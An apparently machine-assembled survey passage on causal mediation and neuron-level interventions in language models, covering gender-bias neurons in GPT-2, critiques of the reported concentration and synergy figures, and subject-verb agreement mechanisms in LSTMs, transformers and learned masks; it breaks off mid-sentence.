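Vig and colleagues found that about 4% of the neurons in GPT-2 small were enough to match the joint effect of the whole model. This is close to 384 neurons, or four of their blocks of 96. Of these, 57% (about 219) were in the word embeddings, which count as layer 0, or in layer 1, though these two layers contain only 15% of all neurons. Most of the remaining neurons added little, and many reduced the effect.

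The set can have a large effect even if each neuron has a small one. If 384 neurons acted independently, each would need to raise the ratio by only about 1.2% to make it 113 times as large.

The researchers also averaged the individual effects of the top 5% of neurons in each layer. In every trained GPT-2, this average was highest in the embeddings and the first layer, then dropped sharply and rose slightly in the middle layers. Another study of GPT-2 medium, *BiasEdit* (2025), used different sentences and also traced gender bias mainly to the lower layers. In that study, MLPs mattered much more than attention in layers 0 to 5, with a peak at layer 5.

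Vig and colleagues also tested Transformer-XL, XLNet and three models that fill in missing words instead of continuing a text (BERT, DistilBERT and RoBERTa). None of the five had GPT-2's sharp drop after the embeddings. In most, the scores fell gradually towards zero, while in Transformer-XL they rose through the first third of the layers. The researchers had no convincing explanation. The total effects also differed widely, from 0.7 in the smaller XLNet to 36.2 in Transformer-XL.

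To study attention heads, the researchers used Winobias, a dataset of sentences about two people. In one example, "The nurse examined the farmer for injuries because she", the pronoun refers to the nurse if the sentence continues with "was caring" and to the farmer if it continues with "was screaming". Overwriting 10 of GPT-2 small's 144 heads had as much effect as overwriting all of them, and the first six chosen were in layers 4 and 5.

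### How much of the 4% follows from the design?

Vig and colleagues' figures let us compare the 4% with what the experiment's design guarantees, though they don't make this comparison themselves. GPT-2 small receives the word "nurse" only as an embedding of 768 numbers. Replacing all 768 with the values for "man" makes the model process "The man said that" instead. So these 768 neurons, 7.7% of the 9,984, must produce the full effect, even in a model with random weights.

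No other layer has this guarantee. Overwriting all of layer 5 at the word "nurse", for example, does not stop later words from taking in information about the nurse through attention in the earlier layers.

The ranking therefore reduces the number of neurons needed from 768, which were already certain to suffice, to about 384. This shows that the he/she ratio depends much more on some neurons than on others. But "half the width of one layer" is a more informative description than "4% of the model", because one layer is a smaller share of a deeper model. In a GPT-2 with $L$ layers, the embeddings make up $1/(L+1)$ of the neurons, which is 14% in distil, 7.7% in small, 4.0% in medium and 2.0% in XL. Finding that 4% of neurons suffice in GPT-2 medium would be uninformative, because the embeddings alone make up that share.

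Neurons that reduce the effect can also make it look more concentrated than it is. Suppose 100 independent neurons matter equally, but 60 add 1 to the gap between the scores of "he" and "she" and 40 subtract 1. Together they add 20, and so do any 20 of the neurons that add 1. One could then report that 20% of the neurons carry the full effect, although it isn't concentrated at all. Since many neurons in GPT-2 small reduce the effect, this could partly explain why 4% of them are enough. The same could be true of the heads, many of which also reduce the effect, although the design doesn't guarantee that ten will be enough.

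The 384 neurons match the total effect averaged across prompts, but they could overshoot it on some prompts and fall short on others. The full embedding layer reproduces the total effect on every prompt.

The two sets also differ in location. At least 43% of the 384 neurons are outside the embeddings, yet the embeddings alone are enough. The 57% therefore describes where the neurons with the highest individual scores are, and doesn't show that the effect needs the other layers. The differences between GPT-2 and the other models need the same caution, because in all of them the embedding layer as a whole carries the entire effect, even where its neurons have little effect individually.

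A comparison with random sets of 384 neurons would show how much the ranking contributes. The control with random weights instead tests whether the effect comes from training.

### Do the neurons amplify one another?

Vig and colleagues base their claim of synergy on the difference between the sum of the individual effects and the joint effect. The last column of the table below, which is not theirs, gives the largest joint effect possible without any interaction if every prompt behaved like the average one.

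| Model | Sum of individual effects | Joint effect | Maximum without interaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distil | 6.8 | 130.9 | 897 |
| Small | 4.0 | 112.3 | 54 |
| Medium | 3.5 | 116.0 | 32 |
| Large | 2.1 | 96.9 | 7 |
| XL | 2.9 | 225.2 | 17 |

Independent neurons multiply the ratio, each by a factor of $1 + \text{IE}_i$, so

$$\text{IE}_{\text{all}} = \prod_i (1 + \text{IE}_i) - 1 \;\leq\; e^{\sum_i \text{IE}_i} - 1$$

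The two sides are nearly equal when each effect is small. For GPT-2 small, the maximum is $e^{4.0} - 1 \approx 54$, so multiplication could account for about half of the joint effect of 112.3, while addition accounts for 4.0. The discrepancy is small on a logarithmic scale, where the joint effect is ln 113.3 ≈ 4.7 and the individual effects contribute at most 4.0.

In distil, the maximum is about seven times the measured effect, so these averages show no sign of amplification. One reason may be that layers overlap, so the sum can count the same influence twice. But in large and XL, multiplication accounts for only a small part of the joint effect.

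Even there, differences between prompts could account for the rest. The exponential of an average is smaller than the average of the exponentials, so a few prompts with large effects can push up the joint effect even if the neurons don't interact. If the individual effects in GPT-2 large summed to 6.84 on a tenth of the prompts and to 1.57 on the others, the average sum would be 2.1, and independent neurons would have an average joint effect of about 97, as measured. In GPT-2 small, sums of 2.64 on half the prompts and 5.36 on the other half would give the measured 112.

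Overlap between layers strengthens the case for interaction. The embeddings alone produce the full joint effect, so one could leave the later layers out of the sum. If their individual effects are positive overall, leaving them out would lower the maximum further. The published averages therefore leave the question open, and settling it would require comparing the changes in the log ratio for each prompt separately.

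The same arithmetic affects the comparison with attention heads. On Winobias, the sum of the heads' individual effects differed from their joint effect by at most 11.3%, and Vig and colleagues concluded that heads work mostly independently. But the total effect on Winobias is only 0.25 in GPT-2 small, and small effects nearly add up even when they multiply. Two 10% increases multiply to a 21% increase, close to the 20% from adding them. So some of the contrast between cooperating neurons and independent heads may reflect the size of the effects.

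### Other ways to measure the change

Vig and colleagues repeated parts of the analysis with three other measures. All of them first rescale the probabilities of the two pronouns to sum to 1. In the earlier example, the rescaled probability of "he" is 12.2% after "The nurse said that" and 92.9% after "The man said that".

The normalised difference subtracts the probability of "she" from that of "he" and compares the results before and after the edit. The other two measure the distance between the two distributions, $P$ and $Q$:

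$$D_{\text{TV}} = \tfrac{1}{2} \sum_a |P(a) - Q(a)|, \qquad D_\infty = \max_a \left| \ln \frac{P(a)}{Q(a)} \right|$$

For the nurse, the normalised difference changes by 1.62 and the total variation distance $D_{\text{TV}}$ is 0.81. $D_\infty$ is 2.52 because the probability of "she" falls by a factor of 12.4. The original measure gives 92.6 for the same edit. Neither $D_{\text{TV}}$ nor $D_\infty$ shows the direction of the change, so a neuron that makes the prediction more stereotyped can score as high as one that makes it less stereotyped.

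The researchers found that the relative pattern across layers and heads stayed similar, though the effects were less sparse in absolute terms. Comparisons between models depend more on the choice of measure. On Winobias, the total effect in XL is about nine times that in distil with the original ratio, but only 1.3 times with the total variation distance. Vig and colleagues don't report the sum and joint effect of neurons under the other measures, though this would be a useful test of synergy. The normalised difference cannot change by more than 2, so it would leave much less room for the joint effect to exceed the sum.

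### Singular "they"

Vig and colleagues also changed each profession to "person" and measured the probability of "they". The total effects were much smaller, at 8.3 in distil, 7.5 in small, 9.6 in medium and 12.5 in large. The effects also varied less between prompts, partly because "they" was always unlikely. After "The … said that" in distil, its probability ranged from 0.2% to 4.2% across professions, compared with 1.1% to 31.8% for "he".

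In GPT-2 medium, the strongest neurons for this edit were spread across all the layers. *Investigating Gender Bias in Language Models Using Causal Mediation Analysis*, the shorter conference version of the study by Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues, reports that in GPT-2 small only about 30 of the top 100 neurons for "they" were in the embeddings or layer 1. The researchers conclude that the embeddings lack information about gender-neutral reference. Still, 30 is about twice the 15 expected if the top neurons were spread evenly.

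It is unclear what the experiment measures, because "they" can also be plural. In "The accountant said that they need to pay taxes", "they" may refer to people other than the accountant. The probability of "they" as the next word combines both meanings, and the researchers had no way to separate them.

One could let GPT-2 continue each prompt and have a newer model classify every "they" as plural, generic singular or specific singular. Hartmann (2026), in *Who is the Pronoun Pro?*, tested people and language models on this task with 174 uses of "they" from Reddit. The best model, Kimi K3, was right 94.5% of the time, compared with 86.2% for the majority vote of the human annotators. However, Hartmann excluded fully ambiguous cases, and some of GPT-2's continuations would probably be too short or vague to classify.

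### What a he/she ratio leaves out

The ratio uses only the probabilities of "he" and "she". After "The nurse said that", these add up to 25.5%, and the other 74.5% could be distributed among other words in any way without changing the ratio. This matters more in some newer models. *A Mechanistic Understanding of Pronoun Fidelity in LLMs* (Trinley, Alabi and colleagues, 2026) compared the probabilities of "he", "she" and "they" for 60 occupations in ten models. In Llama-3.1-70B, "they" was the most likely of the three for at least 46 occupations, so a he/she ratio would miss the most likely pronoun. But *Gender Inclusivity Fairness Index (GIFI)* (2025) tested 22 models with neutral prompts about occupations and found that the models still underused "they" and mostly followed gender stereotypes.

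The original definition also doesn't separate a general preference for one pronoun from stereotypes about particular professions. Trinley and colleagues found that the 1-billion-parameter version of OLMo-2, an open model, preferred "he" for all 60 occupations, including nurse, while the 7-billion-parameter version preferred "she" for 55 of them. The smaller model's ratio for "nurse" would therefore count as anti-stereotypical, even though the model preferred "he" for every other occupation too.

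What an unbiased model should do is also debatable. Vig and colleagues treat equal probabilities as the ideal, but one could also compare a model with the actual workforce. Gadhia, Hoyle and Stańczak (2026), in *Analyzing Occupational Gender Bias across the LLM Training Lifecycle*, did this for OLMo 3 by asking it, without specifying gender, to write stories about workers in 15 occupations. The model made the characters women more often than US employment figures would suggest, except in the most male-dominated occupations. Training after the initial learning from text increased this tendency, and by the last stage the odds of a female character were 3.14 times those in the original model. The differences between occupations still followed the stereotypes.

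The prompts also limit what the experiment can show. Reviewers for NeurIPS, the conference that accepted the paper, objected that it tests bias only in single words, and that verbs such as "cry" and "drive" may carry gender associations too. The experiment can't isolate those associations because the verb is the same before and after the edit. One reviewer also worried about hidden causes that affect both the mediator and the outcome. These are a standard problem in medical studies but less of one here, because the researchers set the neurons' values themselves. Vig and colleagues acknowledge that their templates don't cover all forms of gender bias and that the results may not carry over to languages other than English.

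A model can have biased internal representations without showing bias in the measured output. In *Who Do Language Models Think Is Competent?*, Fuentes and Mueller (2026) studied how several open models represent a user's expertise. Gender, race and socioeconomic status affected this representation even when tests of the models' answers found no difference between groups. Changing the representation directly could also change the answers. A search based only on the he/she ratio would miss neurons that affect other answers but not that ratio.

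## Which neurons make the verb agree with its subject?

In an LSTM trained on Wikipedia, two of the 1,300 units keep track of whether the subject is singular or plural until the verb. In transformers, the answer depends much more on how researchers choose and count the neurons. Researchers who ranked GPT-2 medium's neurons needed 17.5% of them to match the effect of changing the subject. In a newer model, 18 neurons and one attention head capture most of the agreement signal.

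### The test

In "The key to the cabinets is next to the coins", the verb agrees with "key", although "cabinets" is closer. Nouns like "cabinets" are called attractors, because a model that follows the most recent noun would choose "are". Only "is" is correct here, whereas either "he" or "she" can follow "The nurse said that". The model passes the test if "is" is more likely than "are" after "The key to the cabinets", so random guessing would score 50%.

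Attractors still cause errors. *Disaggregation Reveals Hidden Training Dynamics* (2025) notes that language models make agreement errors in the kinds of complex sentences that people also find difficult. This may mean the models rely on specific patterns instead of a general rule.

### Two number units in an LSTM

Lakretz and colleagues generated 600 sentences for each combination of sentence type, subject number and attractor number. The table shows the percentage of sentences for which the network gave the correct verb form a higher probability than the incorrect one, both intact and with either of the two number units set to zero. A dash means that zeroing the unit reduced this percentage by less than 10%.

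| Sentences like | Intact | Unit 776 off | Unit 988 off |
|---|---|---|---|
| the boys greet | 100 | – | – |
| the boys near the cars greet | 99.0 | 78.3 | – |
| the boys near the car greet | 92.0 | 48.0 | – |
| the boys near Pat greet | 68.9 | 39.9 | – |
| the boy near the car greets | 99.2 | – | – |
| the boy near the cars greets | 87.2 | – | 54.2 |
| the boy near the cars kindly greets | 91.2 | – | 54.0 |
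| Sentences from real text | 93.9 | 75.3 | – |

Unit 776 affects agreement only when the subject is plural, and unit 988 only when it is singular. Removing unit 988 has little visible effect on real text, so Lakretz and colleagues recommend testing with carefully constructed sentences.

At a plural subject, unit 776's gates clear its old value and store a new one, then keep words such as "car" from changing it until the verb. Unit 988 does the same for singular subjects. Both units have output weights of opposite sign for singular and plural verbs, so the stored value makes one form more likely and the other less likely. The main findings also held in copies of the network trained from other random starting points.

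Zeroing any single unit did little harm to accuracy on short sentences such as "the boys greet", so Lakretz and colleagues looked for other units with the same kind of output weights. They found ten, which encode the number of the last noun, whatever its role in the sentence. Zeroing all ten together reduced accuracy on the short sentences significantly more than zeroing random sets of ten, based on 1,000 such sets. Zeroing units only one at a time would have missed them.

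Something must also control when the number units store the subject's number and when they discard it. To find it, the researchers trained a regression to predict, from the units' activity, how many phrases are still open at each word of a sentence, and selected the units with exceptionally large weights. Zeroing these "syntax units" together hurt agreement across an intervening noun more than zeroing random sets of the same size, though in one condition the difference was only marginally significant (p = 0.052).

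One of them, unit 1150, is active from the subject to the verb and drops sharply afterwards, even when a relative clause with its own verb comes in between. It has unusually strong positive connections to the forget gates of both number units and unusually strong negative connections to their input gates. While active, it therefore pushes the number units to keep their stored values. This explanation is inferred from the connection weights and the timing of the activity. Removing unit 1150 alone did not consistently reduce accuracy to chance, so it is probably not the only control on the gates.

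### Measuring GPT-2 one neuron at a time

Finlayson, Shieber and colleagues (2021), in *Causal Analysis of Syntactic Agreement Mechanisms in Neural Language Models*, applied the method from the gender bias study to agreement. Their edit changes the number of the subject, for example from "athlete" to "athletes". They sampled 300 prompts for each of six structures:

| Structure | Example | Does the verb directly follow its subject? |
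|---|---|---|
| Simple | The athlete confuses | yes |
| Within a relative clause | The friend that the lawyers like | yes |
| One adverb | The kids gently admire | no |
| Two adverbs | The father openly and deliberately avoids | no |
| Prepositional phrase | The mother behind the cars approves | no |
| Across a relative clause | The farmer that the parents love confuses | no |

The measure is again a ratio, with the originally wrong form on top. Let $G_{\text{sg}}$ be how many times likelier the correct verb is than the wrong one after the singular subject, and $G_{\text{pl}}$ the same for the plural subject. The total effect of changing the subject is then

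$$\text{Total effect} = G_{\text{sg}} \cdot G_{\text{pl}} - 1$$

If "confuses" is 40 times as likely as "confuse" after "The athlete", and "confuse" is 50 times as likely as "confuses" after "The athletes", the total effect is 1,999 (40 × 50 − 1). Ratios of 0.5 and 4,000 would give the same total effect, but the model would then give the wrong verb, "confuse", twice the probability of "confuses" after "The athlete". A large total effect therefore shows that the verb responds strongly to the subject, but not that the model is accurate.

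When the verb directly follows its subject, the total effects in GPT-2 range from about 1,000 to 5,000, far above those for gender bias. Larger models don't have consistently larger effects. Adverbs between the subject and verb increase the effect, perhaps because they signal that a verb is coming, while prepositional phrases and relative clauses reduce it. "Openly and deliberately" separates the subject and verb by as many words as "behind the cars" does, so the type of phrase between them matters more than the distance.

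GPT-2 always preferred the correct verb form more strongly when the subject was plural. Finlayson and colleagues suggest that the model treats the plural verb, which has no ending in English, as a default. Later work on other models suggests the opposite. In *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models*, Solinsky and Pakhomov (2026) used sparse autoencoders, which break a layer's output into a short list of more interpretable features. Removing the "plural" features at the subject of a prompt like "the men in the park" made Pythia-70M, a small open model, choose a singular verb. The "singular" features had less influence, so Solinsky and Pakhomov conclude that the model marks the plural and leaves the singular unmarked. The choice of verbs may explain part of the disagreement. Solinsky and Pakhomov compared forms such as "is" and "are", while the GPT-2 study used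 verbs like "admire", whose bare form is usually more common than the form in "-s".

### Two patterns across the layers

Finlayson and colleagues averaged the indirect effects of the 5% of neurons with the largest effects in each layer. When the verb directly follows the subject, this average keeps rising towards the top of the model. When anything comes between them, even one adverb, the average peaks in the embeddings and again in the upper-middle layers, then falls to zero at the top. The researchers interpret this as evidence of two mechanisms, one for adjacent words and another for longer distances, similar to the two kinds of units in the LSTM.

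They also asked whether different structures rely on the same neurons. For each pair of structures, they computed what percentage of the top 5% of neurons in a layer were the same; chance would give about 5%. In layer 21 of GPT-2 medium's 24 layers, the pattern of overlap resembled what grammatical similarity would predict. For example, structures with an attractor between subject and verb shared more neurons with one another. However, the researchers chose this layer because it matched best, and they had adjusted their formula for grammatical similarity to give more intuitive results. The overlap is therefore stronger evidence that structures share neurons than that the amount they share closely tracks grammatical similarity.

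The study measured only individual neurons. Finlayson and colleagues recommended testing groups as the next step.

### Growing sets in five languages

In *Causal Analysis of Syntactic Agreement Neurons in Multilingual Language Models*, Mueller, Xia and Linzen (2022) translated the prompts into French, German, Dutch and Finnish and tested both left-to-right and masked models. Masked models such as BERT fill in missing words and can use the text on both sides of the gap, as in "The doctor near the cars [gap] it". The multilingual models were XGLM, which reads from left to right, and mBERT, a version of BERT.

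As in the gender bias study, the researchers ranked the neurons and added them in blocks of 128 for GPT-2 medium and XGLM, and 96 for the BERT models. The first figure in each cell below is the percentage of neurons at which the joint effect reached the total effect, and the second is the percentage at which the joint effect was largest. All figures are for simple sentences such as "The athlete confuses".

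| Model | English | French | German | Dutch | Finnish |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Masked, one language | 1.0 / 5.8 | 6.7 / 10.6 | 1.0 / 8.7 | 1.0 / 5.8 | 1.0 / 4.8 |
| mBERT | 1.0 / 8.7 | 3.8 / 29.8 | 1.0 / 6.7 | 1.0 / 2.9 | not tested |
| GPT-2 medium | 17.5 / 25.0 | not tested | not tested | not tested | not tested |
| XGLM | 4.5 / 16.5 | 3.5 / 24.0 | 1.5 / 18.0 | 0.5 / 37.5 | not tested |

The smallest figures are the lowest the method can report. One block is 1.0% of a BERT model and 0.5% of XGLM, so the true number could be much lower. Total effects are often about a hundred times smaller in masked models than in left-to-right models, so they are easier to reach. Mueller, Xia and Linzen warn against comparing the first percentages across the two types of model for this reason.

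GPT-2's 17.5% is 35 blocks, or 4,480 neurons. This is surprisingly many, because a much smaller set is certain to work. In "The athlete", the subject is the last word before the verb, and the only earlier word, "The", is the same in "The athletes". Overwriting all 1,024 neurons of any one layer at "athlete" with their values from "The athletes" must therefore reproduce the prediction for "The athletes" exactly. One layer is 4% of GPT-2 medium's neurons, so the set chosen by ranking is more than four times as large as one that can be chosen without measurements.

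A likely reason is duplication between layers. For adjacent words, the individual effects are largest in the upper layers, so the ranking can select the same coordinate in several neighbouring layers, and the extra copies add little. The 17.5% therefore reflects the ranking more than the number of neurons GPT-2 needs for agreement. Other researchers have since trained on/off masks for agreement neurons, which can account for these overlaps.

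### When part of the model has a larger effect than the whole

In all of these models, the joint effect rose above the total effect as the set grew, and then fell back to it.

The effect peaks before all the neurons are in the set because some of them lower the correct verb's score relative to the incorrect verb's. Suppose that changing "athlete" to "athletes" raises the plural verb's score relative to the singular verb's by 7, with some neurons contributing a total of +9 and the rest −2. Overwriting all of them gives an effect of $e^7 - 1 \approx 1{,}096$, while overwriting only those with positive contributions gives $e^9 - 1 \approx 8{,}102$. The ranking puts those neurons first, so the effect grows as they are added and shrinks as the rest are added.

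The contrast was greatest in mBERT, where the total effect for simple sentences was close to zero but the best set had an effect of about 340. The remaining neurons therefore cancelled a gain of about $\ln 341 \approx 5.8$ on the logarithmic scale. Mueller, Xia and Linzen conclude that tests of a model's answers underestimate how sensitive masked models are to grammar, because many neurons with weak preferences for other things interfere.

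The peak comes from a combination of values that no sentence produces, because the helpful neurons are set for a plural subject while the opposing ones are still set for a singular. Any model whose neurons have effects in both directions will show a peak if one adds the positive ones first, whether or not it has learned agreement. To find out how much of the 340 reflects grammar, one could repeat the procedure with a pair of words unrelated to the subject's number, and rank the neurons on different sentences from those used to measure the joint effect. The peak also explains why the "1.0%" for mBERT means so little, since almost any block of helpful neurons will reach a total effect near zero.

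In XGLM, by contrast, nearly every additional block increased the effect when a relative clause with a singular noun separated subject and verb. The researchers infer that most of the model's neurons take part in long-range agreement. But as with "nurse" and "man", the 1,024 embedding neurons of the edited word are enough to produce the total effect. The slow rise shows that the ranking spreads the effect over many neurons, which doesn't mean the model needs them all.

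### Are these neurons specific to agreement?

Mueller, Xia and Linzen compared the top 30 neurons for different structures and languages. Two random sets of 30 from mBERT would have an 8.6% chance of sharing at least one neuron. In English, the sets for different structures overlapped far more than chance would predict. Across languages, the overlap in XGLM was smaller but still significant, and it was no greater for the same structure than for different ones. In mBERT, most overlaps between languages were not significant. Most agreement neurons therefore seem to be specific to one language, with a few shared across languages in XGLM.

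A neuron could score highly for agreement simply because it responds to common word pairs. To test this, the researchers used fixed pairs such as "coaxial cable" and "police officer". They changed "coaxial" to "police" and measured how the ratio between "officer" and "cable" changed. A second test examined plausibility over a longer distance, comparing "red" and "square" as continuations of "The apple is" and "The T.V. is". The top neurons in these tests had almost no overlap with the top neurons for agreement.

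This rules out neurons that track familiar combinations in general, but not neurons that respond to plural nouns whether or not a verb follows. A closer comparison would use something else that depends on number, such as the choice between "its" and "their". The particular words also matter. When the researchers replaced the nouns and verbs with shorter, more common ones, the old and new top neurons overlapped less than the top neurons for different structures with the same vocabulary. They acknowledge that specific words may account for a notable part of the overlap. More recent studies compare many more grammatical constructions.

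### One mechanism or two?

The two layer patterns could result from where the researchers intervened. A left-to-right transformer predicts the next word from the top layer at the most recent word. In "The athlete confuses", that word is the subject, so the top-layer neurons at "athlete" feed directly into the prediction of the verb. In "The kids gently admire", the model predicts the verb at "gently". Attention can carry information from a layer at "kids" only to higher layers at "gently", and no layer is higher than the top one. If researchers change neurons only at the subject, the top-layer effect must therefore be zero whenever another word separates the subject from the verb, however the model handles agreement.

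The evidence suggests that Finlayson and colleagues intervened at the subject. They don't state the position, but they follow the method of Vig and colleagues, who always changed neurons at the edited word. Mueller, Xia and Linzen refer to "the subjects on which we intervene". The results also fit. A single adverb switched GPT-2 from one pattern to the other, and the effects in the separated structures fell to exactly the value that this explanation requires.

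The rising pattern for adjacent words shows only that the strongest individual coordinates gain influence through the layers. The amount of number information that matters doesn't rise, because every whole layer at the subject carries the full effect in these sentences.

Finlayson and colleagues found only one pattern in XLNet, with effects near zero in the final layer even when the verb came directly after the subject. They suggested that XLNet learns a single mechanism because it sees words in many different orders during training. But XLNet also predicts each word from a separate slot at that word's own position. It therefore never predicts the verb from the subject's position, so the subject's top-layer neurons can't affect the verb in any structure. This difference in design would produce the same result even without a difference in mechanism.

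Masked models are harder to explain in this way. They predict the verb at the gap, so the top layer at the subject should have no effect, whether or not other words separate the subject from the verb. Yet Mueller, Xia and Linzen found two patterns in these models too, in all five languages, so some difference between the structures must arise in the lower layers. However, they left out the structures with adverbs, so their separated sentences all contained a second noun, and the difference could come from that noun instead of the separation. Hao (2023), in *Verb Conjugation in Transformers Is Determined by Linear Encodings of Subject Number*, found that the number information BERT uses starts at the subject and ends at the verb's position in the last layer. In between, it can spread to other words, especially when the sentence has other clues to the subject's number. The route could therefore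 vary with the sentence even if the model represents number in the same way.

Mueller, Xia and Linzen leave open whether there are two mechanisms or one whose output the model uses differently. The layer patterns in GPT-2 don't establish that there are two. The evidence for two is stronger in the LSTM, where zeroing the long-range units barely affected agreement in short sentences. A direct test in GPT-2 would overwrite neurons at the last word before the verb in every sentence structure and check whether the same neurons affect agreement.

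### From the subject to the verb

Later studies traced the subject's grammatical number beyond the subject itself. Ferrando and Costa-jussà (2024), in *On the Similarity of Circuits across Languages*, replaced activations at every position in Google's open 18-layer model Gemma 2B. In sentences like "The executive that embarrassed the manager has", the early layers at "executive" strongly affected the model's choice of verb. Around layer 13, an attention head carried the number to the last word before the verb, where MLP neurons turned it into a preference for one verb form.

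One neuron in that layer's MLP contributed most. It favours plural forms such as "are" and "were" when its value is positive, and singular forms such as "is" and "was" when its value is negative. It thus handles both singular and plural, for which the LSTM used two separate units. The same head and neuron were also important in Spanish. This is more sharing between languages than in XGLM, but the studies looked at different kinds of neurons.

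Finlayson and colleagues found no clear role for GPT-2's attention heads in subject-verb agreement. This may be because they followed the gender bias study's method, which changes how much each head attends to each word. Switching the subject from "author" to "authors" should have little effect on where a head attends, but it does change what the head copies from the subject.

This transfer is easier to see in a very small transformer. *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers* (2026) trained one with two layers and one head per layer on artificial sentences with up to three attractors. A special marker always stood where the verb should go, so the model never had to predict the verb at the subject. The model was more than 99% accurate with any number of attractors. Blocking attention from the marker to the subject in the second layer reduced accuracy to about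 50% in three of four training runs. In the fourth, some of the information went through the first layer, and blocking both layers reduced accuracy just as much. A single transfer step can therefore work across different distances, at least in a model this simple.

The most detailed neuron-level study is Yao, Boguraev and colleagues (2026), in *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit*. They worked with larger Pythia models, whose developers released copies from many stages of training. Like the earlier studies, they ranked neurons, in this case with a gradient-based score for MLP neurons at the subject. They then tested the top of the ranking on separate sentences. Let $G_b$ be the average log ratio between the verb that fits the original sentence and the other form, and $G_s$ the value of the same log ratio after the subject changes number. For a set of neurons $S$,

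$$\text{Necessity} = \frac{G_b - G_{S \leftarrow \text{mean}}}{G_b}, \qquad \text{Sufficiency} = \frac{G_b - G_{S \leftarrow s}}{G_b - G_s}$$

The first measure compares the intact model with one in which the neurons are set to their average values, and the second sets them to their values from the changed sentence. Yao and colleagues looked for the smallest set of top-ranked neurons that scored at least 50% on both measures.

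Pythia-1B learned agreement within the first 2% of training, but the neurons responsible kept changing. The smallest set had about 42 neurons at step 8,000, 21 at step 18,000 and 41 at step 50,000, while accuracy stayed high. All 21 neurons in the middle set were also in the earlier one, and 20 of them were in the later one. The attention heads changed more, with two heads transferring the grammatical number early in training and a different one doing so later. In the finished model, Yao and colleagues reduced the mechanism to 18 neurons and one head. They report that it also works for other forms of agreement and on sentences from Wikipedia.

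Pythia-1B has 131,072 MLP neurons, so 18 is about 0.014% of them, compared with 17.5% of the layer outputs in GPT-2 medium. Much of this difference comes from how the studies count. Values copied from layer to layer inflate a ranking of layer outputs, but MLP neurons have no such copies. The count of 18 also excludes the attention head, which adds many more numbers. The 50% threshold is also much easier to reach than the total effect. In the fully trained Pythia-1B, the average log ratio is 3.48. If it is equally large in both directions, changing the subject multiplies the ratio of the two verb forms by $e^{6.96} \approx 1{,}050$. A set with 50% sufficiency multiplies it by only $e^{3.48} \approx 32$, which is about 3% of the total effect on the scale used for GPT-2.

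## Can probes or learned masks choose a better set than ranking?

Learned masks can choose a better set than ranking because training adjusts the mask for all the neurons together, which accounts for interactions between them. In one comparison on GPT-2 medium, the neurons chosen by a learned mask had a larger effect than those chosen by top-k selection. The mask came close to greedy selection and took less than a two-hundredth as long. Probes are less suited to the task because they select neurons that carry information about a property, and those neurons may have little influence on the model's predictions.

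### Learning a mask for an LSTM

De Cao, Schmid and colleagues (2021), in *Sparse Interventions in Language Models with Differentiable Masking*, worked with the LSTM in which Lakretz and colleagues had found the two number units. They looked for a few units, and a fixed value for each, that would make the network prefer the other word, such as "admires" instead of "admire" or "she" instead of "he". Training finds the units and the values together:

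1. Give every unit $i$ a switch $m_i$ and a replacement value $b_i$. If the switch is 1, the replacement overwrites the unit's value $h_i$. If it is 0, the unit keeps its value:

$$\hat{h}_i = (1 - m_i)\,h_i + m_i\,b_i$$

2. Run the network with these values and compare the probability of the word it originally preferred, $d$, with that of the target word, $t$. The intervention succeeds on a sentence if this ratio falls below 1:

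$$L(x) = \frac{p(d \mid x, \hat{h})}{p(t \mid x, \hat{h})}$$

3. Limit the number of switches that are on, $N(m)$, to a maximum $\alpha$, using a penalty with weight $\lambda$:

$$\max_{\lambda \geq 0}\ \min_{m,\,b}\ \sum_x L(x) + \lambda\,\big(N(m) - \alpha\big)$$

The weight $\lambda$ rises while too many switches are on and falls once their number is below the limit.

Gradient descent works by making small changes, but a switch that is either 0 or 1 can't change by a small amount. De Cao and colleagues therefore replace each switch during training with a random gate $z$, which is often exactly 0 or 1 but can also take values in between. The standard version, called the hard concrete distribution, draws a random number $u$ between 0 and 1 and computes

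$$s = \sigma\!\left(\frac{\ln u - \ln(1-u) + \theta}{\beta}\right), \qquad z = \min\big(1, \max(0,\ 1.2\,s - 0.1)\big)$$

where $\sigma(a) = 1/(1 + e^{-a})$. Training adjusts $\theta$, and a higher $\theta$ makes the gate more likely to be on. The second formula stretches $s$ to the range from −0.1 to 1.1 and then cuts off both ends, so that values below 0 become exactly 0 and values above 1 become exactly 1. With $\theta = 0$ and a typical $\beta$ of 0.66, the gate is 0 in 17% of draws, 1 in another 17%, and in between in the rest.

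The probability that a gate is not 0 is

$$P(z \neq 0) = \sigma(\theta + \beta \ln 11)$$

Adding this up over all gates gives the expected number that are on. The sum changes smoothly with each $\theta$, so gradient descent can reduce it. De Cao and colleagues use a slight variant of these gates in which only the value 0 has a probability of its own, and they add a constraint that discourages values between 0 and 1. They also penalize changes to the network's other predictions, because they wanted units with no other role. After training, they turn a gate fully on if its average value is above 0.5 and fully off otherwise.

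They tested two versions, one that overwrites the units only at the subject and one that overwrites them at every word before the verb or pronoun. Success is the percentage of test sentences in which the preference flipped, and the table gives averages over three runs.

| Behaviour | Words at which units change | Success (%) | Units |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement | subject only | 88.8 | 5.0 |
| Agreement | every word | 99.3 | 3.3 |
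| Gender bias | subject only | 95.8 | 5.7 |
| Gender bias | every word | 100.0 | 3.3 |

For agreement, the every-word version found unit 776, the plural unit, in all 25 runs and unit 988, the singular unit, in 44% of them. It also chose units 79 and 498 in every run, though zeroing units one by one had not revealed them. The mask may often not need unit 988 because the learned values can push unit 776 in either direction.

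The subject-only version chose neither number unit. In all ten runs it chose units 79, 93, 498 and 630. De Cao and colleagues suggest that these units start the memory of the subject's number, which other units or the memory values then hold. This fits the design of the LSTM, because overwriting a unit's output $h$ at the subject leaves its memory value $C$ unchanged, so a number already stored in unit 776 is still there at the next word. The units found to control agreement therefore depend on where in the sentence one intervenes, even with the same selection method.

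For comparison, the researchers trained masks with REINFORCE, an older method that tries complete on/off masks and makes the successful ones more likely. With the same limit on units, REINFORCE took 3.6 hours to reach 87.6% success with 6.0 units, while the relaxed gates took half an hour to reach 92.3% with 4.3 units. With a looser limit, REINFORCE flipped every sentence, but it needed 20 units and 5.2 hours. The researchers did not compare the masks with a ranked or greedily chosen set, so these results show that relaxed gates are a good way to train a mask, but not that a mask beats ranking.

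### Masks compared with ranking in GPT-2

Yan, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-component Causal Tracing in Large Language Models*, made that comparison. Instead of learning replacement values, they use counterfactual activations, as in the experiments on "nurse" and "man". Each component, which can be an attention head or one coordinate of an MLP's output, takes the value

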